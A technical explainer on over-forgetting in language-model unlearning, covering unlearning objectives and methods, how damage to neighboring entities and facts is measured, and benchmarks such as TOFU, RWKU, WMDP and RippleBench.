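# Over-forgetting in language model unlearning: damage to similar entities and related facts

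## What unlearning does and when it forgets too much

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out a chosen piece of knowledge, without retraining it from the beginning. A large language model stores what it learns in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can look up one person's birthday in them and delete it. Most unlearning methods therefore train the finished model a little further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers. The model often stops giving other answers too, which is called over-forgetting, and this loss tends to be greatest for people and topics close to the one being removed.

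Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015, and most early work on it responded to privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation gives people a "right to be forgotten", which they may invoke after a company has trained a model on their data. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, list the uses researchers have added since, including removing copyrighted books, toxic language and knowledge that would help someone build biological or chemical weapons. Copyright lawsuits are another reason for unlearning, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, cite *Kadrey v. Meta* as an example.

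Suppose a company has to make its model forget J. K. Rowling, the author of the Harry Potter novels. Rowling is the target. The forget set is the texts the company uses to carry out the request, perhaps a few hundred questions and answers such as "When was J. K. Rowling born?" The retain set is everything the model should keep, but the term also refers to the small sample of it that the company can train or test on. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), most work on people and other entities turns the request into a list of samples in this way.

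The cleanest remedy would be to train a new model on the same data without the Rowling material. Qiu and colleagues consider this generally infeasible for language models because there is so much training data and outsiders cannot access a company's data. The retrained model is therefore mostly an ideal that practical methods try to approximate.

### The objective and five ways of pursuing it

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the general recipe, which is to look for weights $\theta$ that make a sum of two losses as small as possible:

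$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D \setminus D_f)$$

Here $D$ is all the training data, $D_f$ is the forget set and $D \setminus D_f$ is the rest. The forget loss is low when the model fails on Rowling, the retain loss is low when it still does well elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. Nobody can compute the retain loss over everything a model has learned, so the company picks a sample, and nothing protects knowledge that is neither in the sample nor helped by training on it. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, even say that the retain set "defines the effective forget set".

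The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

**Gradient ascent** trains the model to raise rather than lower the loss $-\log p(y \mid x)$ on the forget set, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ after question $x$. The process has no natural stopping point. Much of any text about Rowling consists of words that have nothing to do with her, so the model loses general ability along with its knowledge of her.

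**Gradient difference** (GradDiff) adds normal training on the retain set. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats the resulting objective as the field's basic baseline. The forget term still has no floor, because $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. It can therefore outweigh the retain term, and earlier work reports that models trained this way remain prone to "catastrophic collapse", in which ordinary responses also break down.

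**Negative preference optimization** (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers as a drop-in repair of gradient ascent, treats each forget answer as a dispreferred response with no preferred one beside it. It compares the current model with a frozen copy from before unlearning. If $r$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the forget answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

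where $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. This loss cannot go below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits that floor with the method's greater stability. Differentiating the formula shows the mechanism: each example receives its gradient-ascent push multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. The factor is 1 at the start, when the two copies agree, and with $\beta = 1$ it has dropped to about 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its old probability. An answer that the model has mostly stopped giving gets little further punishment. As $\beta$ goes to zero the factor stays at 1 and NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

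**Refusal training** fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to the forget questions, or uses a preference method that rewards the refusal over the true answer. This gives some control over the output, which the suppression methods above lack. When Peleg and colleagues asked models about a topic that those methods had suppressed, the replies included gibberish and invented scandals about a real person.

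**Representation misdirection** (RMU) trains the model on forget text, pushing its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes) at one chosen layer toward a fixed random direction so that later layers receive no useful information. Training needs to update only that layer and the two before it.

### What counts as over-forgetting

Whichever method the company picks, it will want to check what else the model forgot, and it makes sense to start with Rowling's neighbors. A neighbor is a person, topic or question outside the target but similar to it in some stated respect. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka et al., 2025) collects three kinds from earlier studies. Mark Twain is a same-domain neighbor because he was also a novelist. Emma Watson is a linked neighbor because she acted in the films of Rowling's books. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" is a same-form neighbor because it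 has the same sentence structure as a forget question but is about an unrelated man.

Studies differ in how strictly they choose neighbors. For its linked neighbors, *Opt-Out* (2024) selects people whose Wikipedia pages and the target's page link to and mention each other, then keeps only the ten most viewed pages over three years. This rule favors famous people, about whom the model has presumably seen a lot of text, so obscure neighbors go untested.

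Unlearning can also cause under-forgetting, in which target facts survive and reappear under another wording or by inference. The model may refuse "When was J. K. Rowling born?" and then answer "Which novelist was born in Yate in July 1965?" Triantafillou and colleagues, drawing on work by Li and others, describe one way this happens: when gradient ascent or NPO lowers the probability of a particular sentence, some of that probability moves to paraphrases with the same content. Coverage is the extent to which unlearning removes knowledge about the target in all its wordings and implications. High coverage requires a good inventory of what the model knows about the target. This is easier to build for celebrities, about whom researchers can often extract many facts from the model, than for the invented authors used in some tests. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) describes the recoverable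 memory about these invented authors as sparse and weakly connected.

Reducing one of these failures tends to make the other worse. Forgetting has to generalize from a few hundred questions about Rowling to every other way of asking about her, without affecting other knowledge. Peleg and colleagues call this an asymmetric generalization problem, because the facts to remove form a finite list, while the facts to keep include everything else and can't all be listed.

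To put a number on over-forgetting, let $A_{\text{ref}}(q)$ be the chance that some reference model answers question $q$ correctly and $A_{u}(q)$ the same chance for the unlearned model. For a question outside the target, over-forgetting is

$$O(q) = A_{\text{ref}}(q) - A_{u}(q)$$

whenever this is positive. Everything then depends on the reference, and the literature uses two. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, subtract from the original model, the one that existed before unlearning, and track the difference at growing distance from the target. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, subtract from the retrained model, so that only losses which retraining would have avoided count as damage.

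### Original model or retrained model

The two references agree if the deleted data had taught the model nothing about the neighbor. Often they had. Articles about Rowling describe the casting of the films, and some of what the model can say about Emma Watson may come from there. Triantafillou and colleagues use the term cross-influence for this: the change in the model's chance of getting one example right when a different example is left out of training. Extended from single examples to a whole forget set, it is exactly the gap between the two references:

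$$\underbrace{A_{\text{orig}} - A_{u}}_{\text{loss against original}} = \underbrace{A_{\text{orig}} - A_{\text{retrained}}}_{\text{cross-influence}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{retrained}} - A_{u}}_{\text{loss against retrained}}$$

Suppose the original model answers 80 of 100 Watson questions correctly and a model retrained without the Rowling articles answers 70. If the unlearned model answers 60, it has over-forgotten by 20 points relative to the original model and by 10 relative to the retrained one. If it answers 75, it has over-forgotten by 5 points relative to the original model but scores 5 points higher than the retrained one, which suggests that the deleted articles still have some influence.

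Dolgova and Stich made the stricter comparison, though only in small image classifiers. They deleted half the pictures of couches from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared several unlearning methods with a network retrained on the remaining data. Averaged over all test images, gradient ascent came close to the retrained network, with 69.6% accuracy against 72.1%. But on test images of couches its accuracy was 31.0% against 49.6%, and it still recognized 68.6% of the deleted pictures, compared with 47.4% for the retrained network. Gradient ascent had forgotten too little about the deleted couches and too much about the others. Zero accuracy on the forget set would have been the wrong goal, because the retrained network learned what a couch looks like from the remaining pictures and recognized nearly half the deleted ones without ever seeing them.

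For language models this comparison is rarely available. Some benchmarks first fine-tune a model on invented authors, so that repeating the fine-tuning without a few of them takes little compute. This isn't possible for Rowling, because text about her appears throughout the pretraining data. Studies of real people therefore usually measure against the original model, and their figures include cross-influence as well as avoidable damage. These figures probably overestimate avoidable damage, at least where the deleted data would have helped with the neighbor.

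Whether to judge an unlearned model against a retrained model or the original depends on why someone asked for the deletion. Yoon and colleagues argue that if the deleted data contributed to a wider ability, a correctly unlearned model must lose that ability to the extent that a retrained one lacks it. This seems correct for a privacy or copyright claim against specific documents. But a company that only wants its model to stop discussing Rowling gains nothing when answers about Emma Watson get worse, so the original model is the better comparison. Yoon and colleagues would answer that the company is doing suppression or editing and should not call it unlearning. Their point about vocabulary is reasonable, but most experiments on over-forgetting concern requests like the company's.

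The term "retrained model" is ambiguous. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish a model retrained without the particular forget examples from one retrained without any example of the same concept, and they reserve the word "unlearning" for attempts to match the second. For Rowling, leaving out a few hundred questions and answers would change almost nothing, because the training data covers her in many other places. Leaving out every document about her would remove the model's knowledge of her, but it would also remove film reviews and cast interviews from which the model learned about other people. Someone has to decide whether to leave out an Emma Watson interview that mentions Rowling once, and that decision affects how much loss of knowledge about Watson counts as legitimate. Using the original model as the baseline has its own faults, but it doesn't require this decision.

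### Hard cases

A fact about a neighbor can reveal the fact that was meant to be forgotten. Suppose the company wants to remove the fact that Rowling's novels became films. The model also knows that Emma Watson played Hermione Granger on screen and that Hermione is a character in Rowling's novels, and together these imply the removed fact. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if logical rules cannot derive it from the facts that remain, and it favors the solution that removes the fewest other facts. Here, removing either premise blocks the deduction, and the one about Hermione's origin is already a fact about Rowling. The model can therefore keep Watson's film role, and losing it is over-forgetting. If every way to block a deduction removes a fact about a neighbor, some loss is unavoidable, and only loss beyond that counts as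 over-forgetting.

Experiments support the worry behind this standard. *UIPE* (2025) fine-tuned a model on target facts and related facts, then unlearned only the target facts in one version and both sets in another. The first version could still rebuild the forgotten facts from the related ones, and removing the related ones as well improved the forgetting. It is hard to decide which related facts to remove, since nobody can list all the related knowledge in a large model. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a fact backward to the premises that support it.

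Retraining does not resolve the matter, because if the facts about Watson came from film pages outside the forget set, the retrained model has them too and can draw the same conclusion. Yoon and colleagues accept that outcome because they hold that a model may use whatever its remaining, authorized data contain, but under the deep standard it is a failure. Unlearning requests usually don't specify which standard applies. For example, a request to forget that Paris is the capital of France may not specify whether the model should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France.

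Unlearning can damage what a model knows about a neighbor when the neighbor shares an attribute with the target. Rowling and Twain are both novelists, so if unlearning works by making the word "novelist" unlikely after a question about Rowling, the word may also become unlikely after a question about Twain. Qiu and colleagues cite Yang and others, who point out that different questions can have the same answer and that a method should not suppress the answer regardless of context. Under both references, the model should still call Twain a novelist, because a model that had never read about Rowling would still have learned what a novelist is from text about thousands of other people.

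It is less clear whether losing rarer attributes counts as over-forgetting. Triantafillou and colleagues delete two circles and a star from a data set of shapes. A model retrained on the rest still gets the deleted circles right because plenty of other circles remain, but it fails on the star because few other stars do. Yate, the English town where Rowling was born, might be a similar case if most of the text that mentions it is about her. A model that can no longer locate Yate has over-forgotten compared with the original model, but possibly not compared with one retrained without the text about Rowling.

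**Another fact about the same thing.** One topic in the SUITE benchmark, by Peleg and colleagues, targets the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The year of the shuttle's first flight has nothing to do with the accident, so they count it as a fact to keep, and it is as close to the target as a retained fact can be. They also keep facts that only share a word with the target, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific. This case looks different from Rowling's only because the company wanted everything about her gone. If she had asked it to remove just her home address, the publication date of her first novel would also be a fact to keep. Privacy requests will often target only some facts about a person, as do two other SUITE topics, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship.

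Compared with the original model, any loss of knowledge about the first flight is over-forgetting. The comparison with a retrained model is less clear, because documents about the accident also tend to mention the shuttle's earlier missions, so deleting them removes information about both. Asking a model to forget a fact is therefore different from asking it to forget the documents that contain it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats the target, its granularity and the boundary of what to retain as things that a benchmark has to turn into test cases.

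### Unavoidable and incidental spread

These cases suggest two sources of loss, which Rinberg and colleagues distinguish. Some loss is unavoidable because a model can rebuild the removed knowledge from harmless fragments, so a clean removal would have to take out the fragments too. Other loss is incidental and happens because things occur together in text without one implying the other. Their example is two researchers whose names often appear side by side in the training data although their work is unrelated. A gradient-based method meant to remove one may suppress both.

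Making a model forget J.K. Rowling can damage its knowledge of Emma Watson in two ways. The model may lose the link between Watson's film role and Rowling's books, which helps reconstruct a fact about Rowling. It may also lose facts about Watson's years at Brown University, which do not help reconstruct anything about Rowling but may appear in articles that also mention Harry Potter. The second loss is incidental and in principle preventable. A before-and-after score on Watson questions combines the two losses. To separate them, a test would have to record whether the answer to each question helps someone work out something about the target.

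The Mandela question fits neither category. His birthday reveals nothing about Rowling, and the two names don't often appear together. But the question shares the wording "When was ... born?" with the forget set, and a model penalized on many such questions may learn to fail on any question of that form. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, conclude that this similarity may matter more than a shared profession or direct connection. This kind of loss is also the easiest to judge, since the original model and any sensible retrained model would both know when Mandela was born.

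## Neighbor test sets: questions about people and topics close to the target

The most direct way to look for over-forgetting is to ask the model a fixed list of questions about neighbors before and after unlearning and compare the scores. Several research groups published such test sets in 2024, which gave early measurements of how much knowledge a model loses about a target's neighbors. The models had about 1 billion to 34 billion parameters, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores below are mostly of historical interest. The test designs matter more, because later studies reuse the questions along with their weaknesses.

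### Invented authors

Nobody outside a model's developer knows how much text about a real novelist the model was trained on. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using 200 invented authors. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 attributes for each author, such as a birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions, and had it write 20 questions with answers. An earlier prompt that specified none of these attributes had produced authors born mostly between 1970 and 1980, with book titles that often used words like "tides" and "shadows".

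The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 questions. The task is then to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data). The retrained model is one fine-tuned on only the remaining authors.

Maini and colleagues test the outcome with four sets of questions, which cover the removed authors, the invented authors the model should still remember, real authors it knows from pretraining, and general world facts. They intended the last three sets to be in order of decreasing relevance to the target, so that a loss limited to the most closely related topics would show up as a difference between sets.

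### Scoring an answer

Most of the scores in this section are ROUGE scores, which compare the text a model writes with a reference answer. ROUGE-L recall takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side, and divides its length by the length of the reference:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common word sequence}}{\text{number of words in the reference answer}}$$

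One of TOFU's reference answers is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that writes the same sentence but ends it with "Romance" matches eight of the ten words and scores 0.8 with a wrong answer. A model that replies only "Historical Fiction" is right but scores 0.2. The measure is still a usable stand-in for accuracy when a fine-tuned model reproduces the phrasing it learned, but a model that knows nothing about these fictional authors scores well above zero. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about them before fine-tuning and 0.98 after, so a score near 0.36 on this set means no knowledge.

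TOFU also measures the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so TOFU adjusts for length by using $P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$, where $a$ is the answer, $q$ is the question and $|a|$ is the number of tokens (the word fragments a model processes) in the answer. For questions about real authors and world facts, it instead divides the probability of the right answer, $a_1$, by the total probability of all the answer choices, $P(a_1 \mid q) / \sum_i P(a_i \mid q)$.

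A third measure, the truth ratio, guards against a model that has lost one particular wording but still leans toward the fact. GPT-4 paraphrases the right answer as $\tilde a$ and writes five wrong answers $\hat a$ in the same style, and

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average over the wrong answers of } P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

On questions the model should still answer, the score is $\max(0, 1 - R_{\text{truth}})$. It is close to 1 when the wrong answers are much less likely than the right one and 0 when they are at least as likely.

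TOFU takes three measures on each of three sets outside the target and combines the nine numbers with a harmonic mean, which a single low value pulls down sharply. If eight numbers are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48. These utility scores also help check the forgetting itself. Maini and colleagues point out that a model that outputs gibberish can pass their test of forgetting, because it gives right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities, but it will do badly on everything else.

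### Losses in order of closeness

Maini and colleagues used gradient difference to remove 10 of 200 invented authors from Llama-2-7B. As unlearning went on, ROUGE fell on all four test sets, and it fell faster on the sets closer to the forget data. Scores dropped sharply on both the removed authors and the retained invented authors. Scores on real authors also dropped but stayed higher, and scores on world facts hardly moved. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the knowledge is entangled.

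Performance fell most on questions about the retained authors, even though gradient difference trains on such questions. With 200 forget questions and five passes through them, the method could sample at most 1,000 of the 3,800 retain questions, leaving at least 2,800 unused. Training on a sample evidently protected the rest only in part.

The ordering is real, but "closeness" here combines several kinds of similarity. The retained authors share a profession, a question style and a fine-tuning run with the removed ones. Real authors share the profession but not the fine-tuning run. Facts learned in a short, recent fine-tuning run may be more fragile than facts from pretraining, which alone could put the retained authors below the real ones. TOFU cannot separate these explanations.

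The pattern did not appear in some runs, where the curves for the four sets overlapped, the scores were extremely low, and the model had started to produce gibberish. In the run with the clean ordering, ROUGE on real authors fell but the probability of the right answer did not. The model had stopped writing the answer but still gave it a higher probability than the alternatives, which looks more like damage to its output than a loss of knowledge.

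### Real people

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning on 200 real people, the most viewed on Wikipedia among those in a public ranking of fame. The benchmark supplies only each person's name. In the experiments, the original model wrote texts about each person, and most of the unlearning methods trained on those texts, with no retain set to protect other knowledge.

To find neighbors, they followed the links on the target's Wikipedia page and filtered the linked entities by popularity and by GPT-4's judgment of how related they were. GPT-4 then wrote ordinary questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. They kept the ones that LLaMA3 8B answered correctly and checked them by hand, ending with 11,379. If the target is Stephen King, the model should forget who wrote *The Shining* but still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

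The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3-Instruct, averaged over 100 targets removed one at a time. Every column shows ROUGE-L recall on a scale of 0 to 100 except the last, which shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Method | Target, fill-in | Target, questions | Neighbors, fill-in | Neighbors, questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
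| Before unlearning | 85.9 | 76.4 | 95.6 | 85.3 | 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 84.6 | 73.6 | 64.9 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 76.0 | 69.9 | 64.8 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 86.9 | 45.6 | 65.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 26.2 | 1.9 | 65.0 | 46.5 | 63.6 |

A common way to compare such losses is the relative utility drop, the share of the original score that unlearning removes:

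$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{S_{\text{before}} - S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}$$

NPO lowered the neighbor score across both formats from 90.7 to 72.6, a relative drop of about 20% ($18.1 / 90.7$). The target's score fell by 67%. The MMLU score fell by only 1.4%, so someone who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that NPO did almost no harm.

A neighbor score also means little without the target score. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. NPO with LoRA kept the neighbor score at 86.7, mostly because it unlearned little, with the target score falling only from 79.6 to 69.7. For each point taken off the target, neighbors lost 0.40 points with LoRA and 0.34 with full training.

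### Refusals that look like lost knowledge

The last two rows of the table show that counting wrong answers can overstate how much a model has forgotten. Putting an instruction in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model has the same knowledge as before. But its score on neighbor questions fell from 85.3 to 46.5, presumably because it applied the instruction to people the instruction was not about.

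Refusal training does change the weights, but its results support the same conclusion. Scores on neighbors fell by a relative 47% on ordinary questions and 9% on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The model seems to have extended its trained refusal to questions about other people while keeping most of the facts. The target shows the same gap, with the fill-in score still at 72.7 after the question score had fallen to 13.4. So the method refuses too many questions about neighbors and forgets too little about the target, and a test set with only ordinary questions would have made both look heavily forgotten.

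A refusal is as useless as a lost fact to someone who wants to know who played Jack Torrance. The difference matters to the developer, because a tendency to refuse is probably easier to train away than a lost fact is to restore, and to anyone studying why similar facts disappear together. A test set can separate the two by counting refusals separately, or by adding a format such as multiple choice or fill-in that makes refusing less likely.

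### Questions the model could not answer before

Jin and colleagues dropped questions that LLaMA3 8B got wrong, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a neighbor set has 100 questions with four choices each. The model knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40, getting 10 of them right, so it scores 70. Unlearning then removes 15 of the 60 known facts, a true loss of 25%. The model now knows 45 answers and guesses 55, so its expected score is 58.75. That is a relative drop of only 16%, because the model still earns points by guessing on questions it never knew.

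Keeping only the 70 questions the model got right at first gives an expected drop of 27%. This is much closer to the true value but slightly too high, because 10 of those 70 correct answers were guesses, and most of them will not be right a second time. Asking each question several times before unlearning and keeping only those the model reliably gets right would reduce the error.

The filter only works for the model used for the filtering. Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, scored 58.3 on neighbors in the same RWKU test before any unlearning, against 90.7 for LLaMA3. Phi-3 lost 7 points under NPO, a relative drop of 12%. This smaller drop doesn't show that Phi-3 retains neighbor knowledge better, because it may never have been able to answer many of the questions.

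Retain training is another reason to filter, as *Opt-Out* illustrates. Its targets are 20 of the most viewed people on Wikipedia, each with ten popular linked neighbors. Some targets share neighbors, so there are 144 different neighbors rather than 200. GPT-4o wrote as many questions as it could from every paragraph of each person's page, leaving about 650 per person after duplicates were removed. These questions must cover many obscure facts.

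The paper uses 80% of the neighbor questions for training and holds back 10% for testing. Its retain score combines ROUGE, probability and truth ratio on neighbor questions and general instructions. After unlearning with the paper's own method, Phi-3.5 Mini's score rose from 34.9 to 49.4, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 51.2 to 46.6. A model cannot gain knowledge of neighbors by forgetting someone, so the retain training must have taught Phi answers or the expected way of phrasing them. Such gains can cancel real losses in an average, so the 14.5-point rise is a poor measure of how many neighbor facts the model lost.

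*Opt-Out* also reports results for training without the neighbor questions, using only general instructions as retain data. Scores on general benchmarks and on forgetting stayed comparable, but the retain score was significantly worse. This agrees with the RWKU table, where general exam scores barely changed despite damage near the target.

### School subjects next to hazardous knowledge

When the target is a field of knowledge, its neighbors are other fields. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They asked about precursors and components rather than the most dangerous facts. As neighbors, they used the MMLU subjects college biology and virology for biology, and college computer science and computer security for cybersecurity.

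Their unlearning method, CUT, was a forerunner of RMU. It pushes the model's activations on hazardous text toward those of a novice, whereas RMU pushes them in a random direction. On Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing would give 25%. Overall MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and accuracy in college biology and college computer science also changed little. But accuracy in virology and computer security dropped steeply, and Li and colleagues write that the method "unlearns too much", since it removed introductory material in both subjects.

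The MMLU average would barely reflect damage to a few subjects. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if unlearning lowered scores by 30 points on two of them and left the rest unchanged, the average over subjects would fall by about one point.

CUT protected general knowledge by training on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also gathered biology and cybersecurity retain sets, which should have defined more precisely what the model was to keep. They found that CUT worked better when the retain text was clearly different from the forget text, because similar text risked reteaching the model what it had just unlearned. So they published the closer sets for others to use but did not train with them, and accepted the damage to the model's knowledge of virology and computer security.

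Researchers still use these questions to compare methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method, UUE, has lower accuracy than RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher MMLU accuracy with both Phi-1.5 and Zephyr-7B, an improvement on both measures. The paper measures utility by average MMLU accuracy, focusing on subjects similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity, but an average over related subjects can still hide the loss of one of them. Li and colleagues already used Zephyr-7B in 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how larger, newer models would behave.

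### Targets with many links

TOFU's fictional authors are not connected to one another, while a real person has colleagues, relatives and employers. Qiu and colleagues' survey lists handling such links as one reason why removing an entity is harder than removing a passage of text. *How Data Inter-connectivity Shapes LLMs Unlearning*, by a different team (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), tested the effect of links directly.

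The team first tried to do this inside TOFU. Nine of its 200 authors were born in the United States, so they compared removing one of those nine with removing an author who was the only one from their country. The difference was small, even after they rewrote half the questions about the American authors to give those authors invented friends, teachers and co-authors.

They then built their own dataset, PISTOL, from made-up contracts. Companies and people have random names such as Empblq LLC, each contract has 20 details such as a signing date, and each detail gets one question with a short answer. Short answers avoid the problem with ROUGE described above, where shared filler words raise the score. The target is a single contract. One candidate was the contract between company A, which had signed eight contracts, and company B, which had signed seven. Another was the contract between A and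 C, a company with no other contract.

The score they report is the distance from perfect unlearning,

$$\text{deviation} = 100 \sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

where $F$ is the ROUGE score on the removed contract, which should be 0, and $R$ the score on retained contracts, which should be 1. Here the score counts matching single words rather than sequences. With gradient difference on Llama-2-7B the deviation was 65.6 for the well-connected contract and 29.4 for the other. The well-connected contract was harder to remove in 14 of the 15 combinations of three models and five methods.

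This result mostly shows under-forgetting. In the Llama-2 example, $F$ was 0.65 for the well-connected contract and 0.28 for the other, while $R$ was about the same, 0.94 and 0.92. The tuning procedure probably explains part of this, because the team chose learning rates that kept $R$ above a threshold and used the same rate for both targets. Most of the extra difficulty therefore appeared as target facts that the model did not forget. There was also some damage to neighbors. In 11 of the 15 combinations, retained contracts scored lower when the target was the well-connected one, though often by only a few points.

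PISTOL's clearest evidence on over-forgetting comes from contracts with no link to the target. Qiu, Shen and colleagues tested one sales contract and one employment contract from a separate group of companies, neither of which shared a party with the removed contract. After gradient ascent removed a sales contract from Llama-2-7B, the unlinked sales contract scored 0.77 and the employment contract 0.96. After it removed an employment contract, the sales contract scored 0.95 and the employment contract 0.74. In both cases, the contract of the same type as the removed one was damaged more. All the contracts came from the same fine-tuning run, so the fragility of newly learned facts cannot explain the difference. The pattern held in nearly every combination after a sales contract was removed, but three of the 15 combinations reversed it after an employment contract was removed.

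Contracts of the same type share both their subject and the wording of their questions, because all sales contracts use one template and all employment contracts another. Either similarity could have caused the damage to spread between them.

### Who decides what counts as a neighbor

For each of these tests, researchers decided in advance where to look for damage, using a human idea of relatedness: the same profession in TOFU, links between web pages in RWKU and *Opt-Out*, and an adjacent school subject in WMDP. A model may not organize its knowledge the same way. Maini and colleagues remark that unlearning biographies of invented authors can make a model answer biographical questions about Barack Obama wrongly, which is unsurprising because training methods are designed to generalize. Obama is a same-form neighbor of the forgotten authors, though he is neither their colleague nor linked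 to them. None of these four test sets isolates same-form neighbors, which Chang and Lee later found to matter a great deal.

*Opt-Out* uses only people as neighbors, so if the target were a novelist, its neighbor test would not cover her books, her publisher or the town where she was born. Both *Opt-Out* and RWKU favor famous neighbors, which is sensible because a model can't lose knowledge it never had. But popular facts appear many times in the training data and may survive unlearning better than rare ones, in which case both tests understate the loss.

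Each test also averages all its neighbors together, or at most splits them into three levels, as TOFU does. An actor in a film of the target's book counts the same as a passing acquaintance with a popular page. RippleBench instead arranges topics by their distance from the target.

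## Measuring damage at increasing distance from the target

The term "ripple effect" comes from knowledge editing, in which researchers change a single fact in a trained model. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2023) uses it for the other facts that should change along with the edited one. For example, a model edited to treat Jack Depp as Johnny Depp's son should also treat him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother.

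When unlearning changes more than its target, the extra changes are mostly unwelcome. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attempt to remove virology knowledge that also makes a model worse at questions about allergies. A test set of neighboring topics catches this only if it includes allergies. RippleBench ranks tens of thousands of topics by their closeness to the target and measures how much performance drops at each step outward. This gives a curve of damage against distance, whereas earlier tests gave one score for neighbors and another for everything else.

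### What the curve plots

Let $\theta$ be the original model and $\theta'$ the unlearned one, and let $U(\theta, c)$ be a score for how well a model does on topic $c$. In RippleBench this is the share of multiple-choice questions about the topic that the model answers correctly. The **knowledge-delta** is the difference between the two models:

$$\Delta(c) = U(\theta, c) - U(\theta', c)$$

If the original model answers four of five questions about rhinoviruses correctly and the unlearned model answers two, the knowledge-delta for rhinoviruses is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. For topics outside the target, this is the same subtraction as in the over-forgetting formula given earlier, with the original model as the reference and a topic instead of a single question.

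The **semantic distance** $d(c, c')$ is any non-negative number that expresses how far topic $c'$ is from topic $c$. It doesn't have to be symmetric. For example, influenza may be an obscure virus's closest relative but have hundreds of closer relatives itself. Rinberg and colleagues mention several ways to compute the distance, including the similarity of two texts' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) and the number of links between two topics in a knowledge graph.

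The **ripple effect** at distance $x$ is then the average knowledge-delta over all topics at that distance from the target:

$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \text{average of } \Delta(c') \text{ over all topics } c' \text{ with } d(c, c') = x$$

Rinberg and colleagues expect a good method to produce a large loss close to the target and a small one far away. They treat the shape of the curve in between as an open question.

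### From 1,273 hazardous questions to 352,961 new ones

The unlearning target in the experiments is the hazardous biology knowledge that the WMDP questions are a proxy for. A four-stage pipeline builds the test.

1. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic, reads each of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions and names its main topic in a few words. A question about how anthrax toxin is produced yields *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax. Many questions share a topic, so this stage ends with 584 seed topics.
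2. A search system over a copy of the English Wikipedia from April 2025 returns the 1,000 articles whose embeddings are closest to each seed topic.
3. Claude extracts five to ten facts from each of these articles and writes five questions from them, each with four answer choices.
4. The original model and the unlearned model answer the questions, and the researchers compute the average loss at each distance.

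The dataset contains 352,961 different questions on 70,706 topics, about 30 times as many questions as RWKU has for its neighbors. Each step away from the target has roughly 2,600 to 2,750 questions, so damage is measured with about as much data far from the target as near it.

There were too many questions to check them all by hand, so Rinberg and colleagues paid crowd workers to test samples. On a set of the easier biology questions, workers answered 76% correctly when they could see the extracted facts and 48% when they could not, so the questions depend on the facts. Neither figure changed much with distance, which matters because a change in difficulty could produce a slope unrelated to unlearning.

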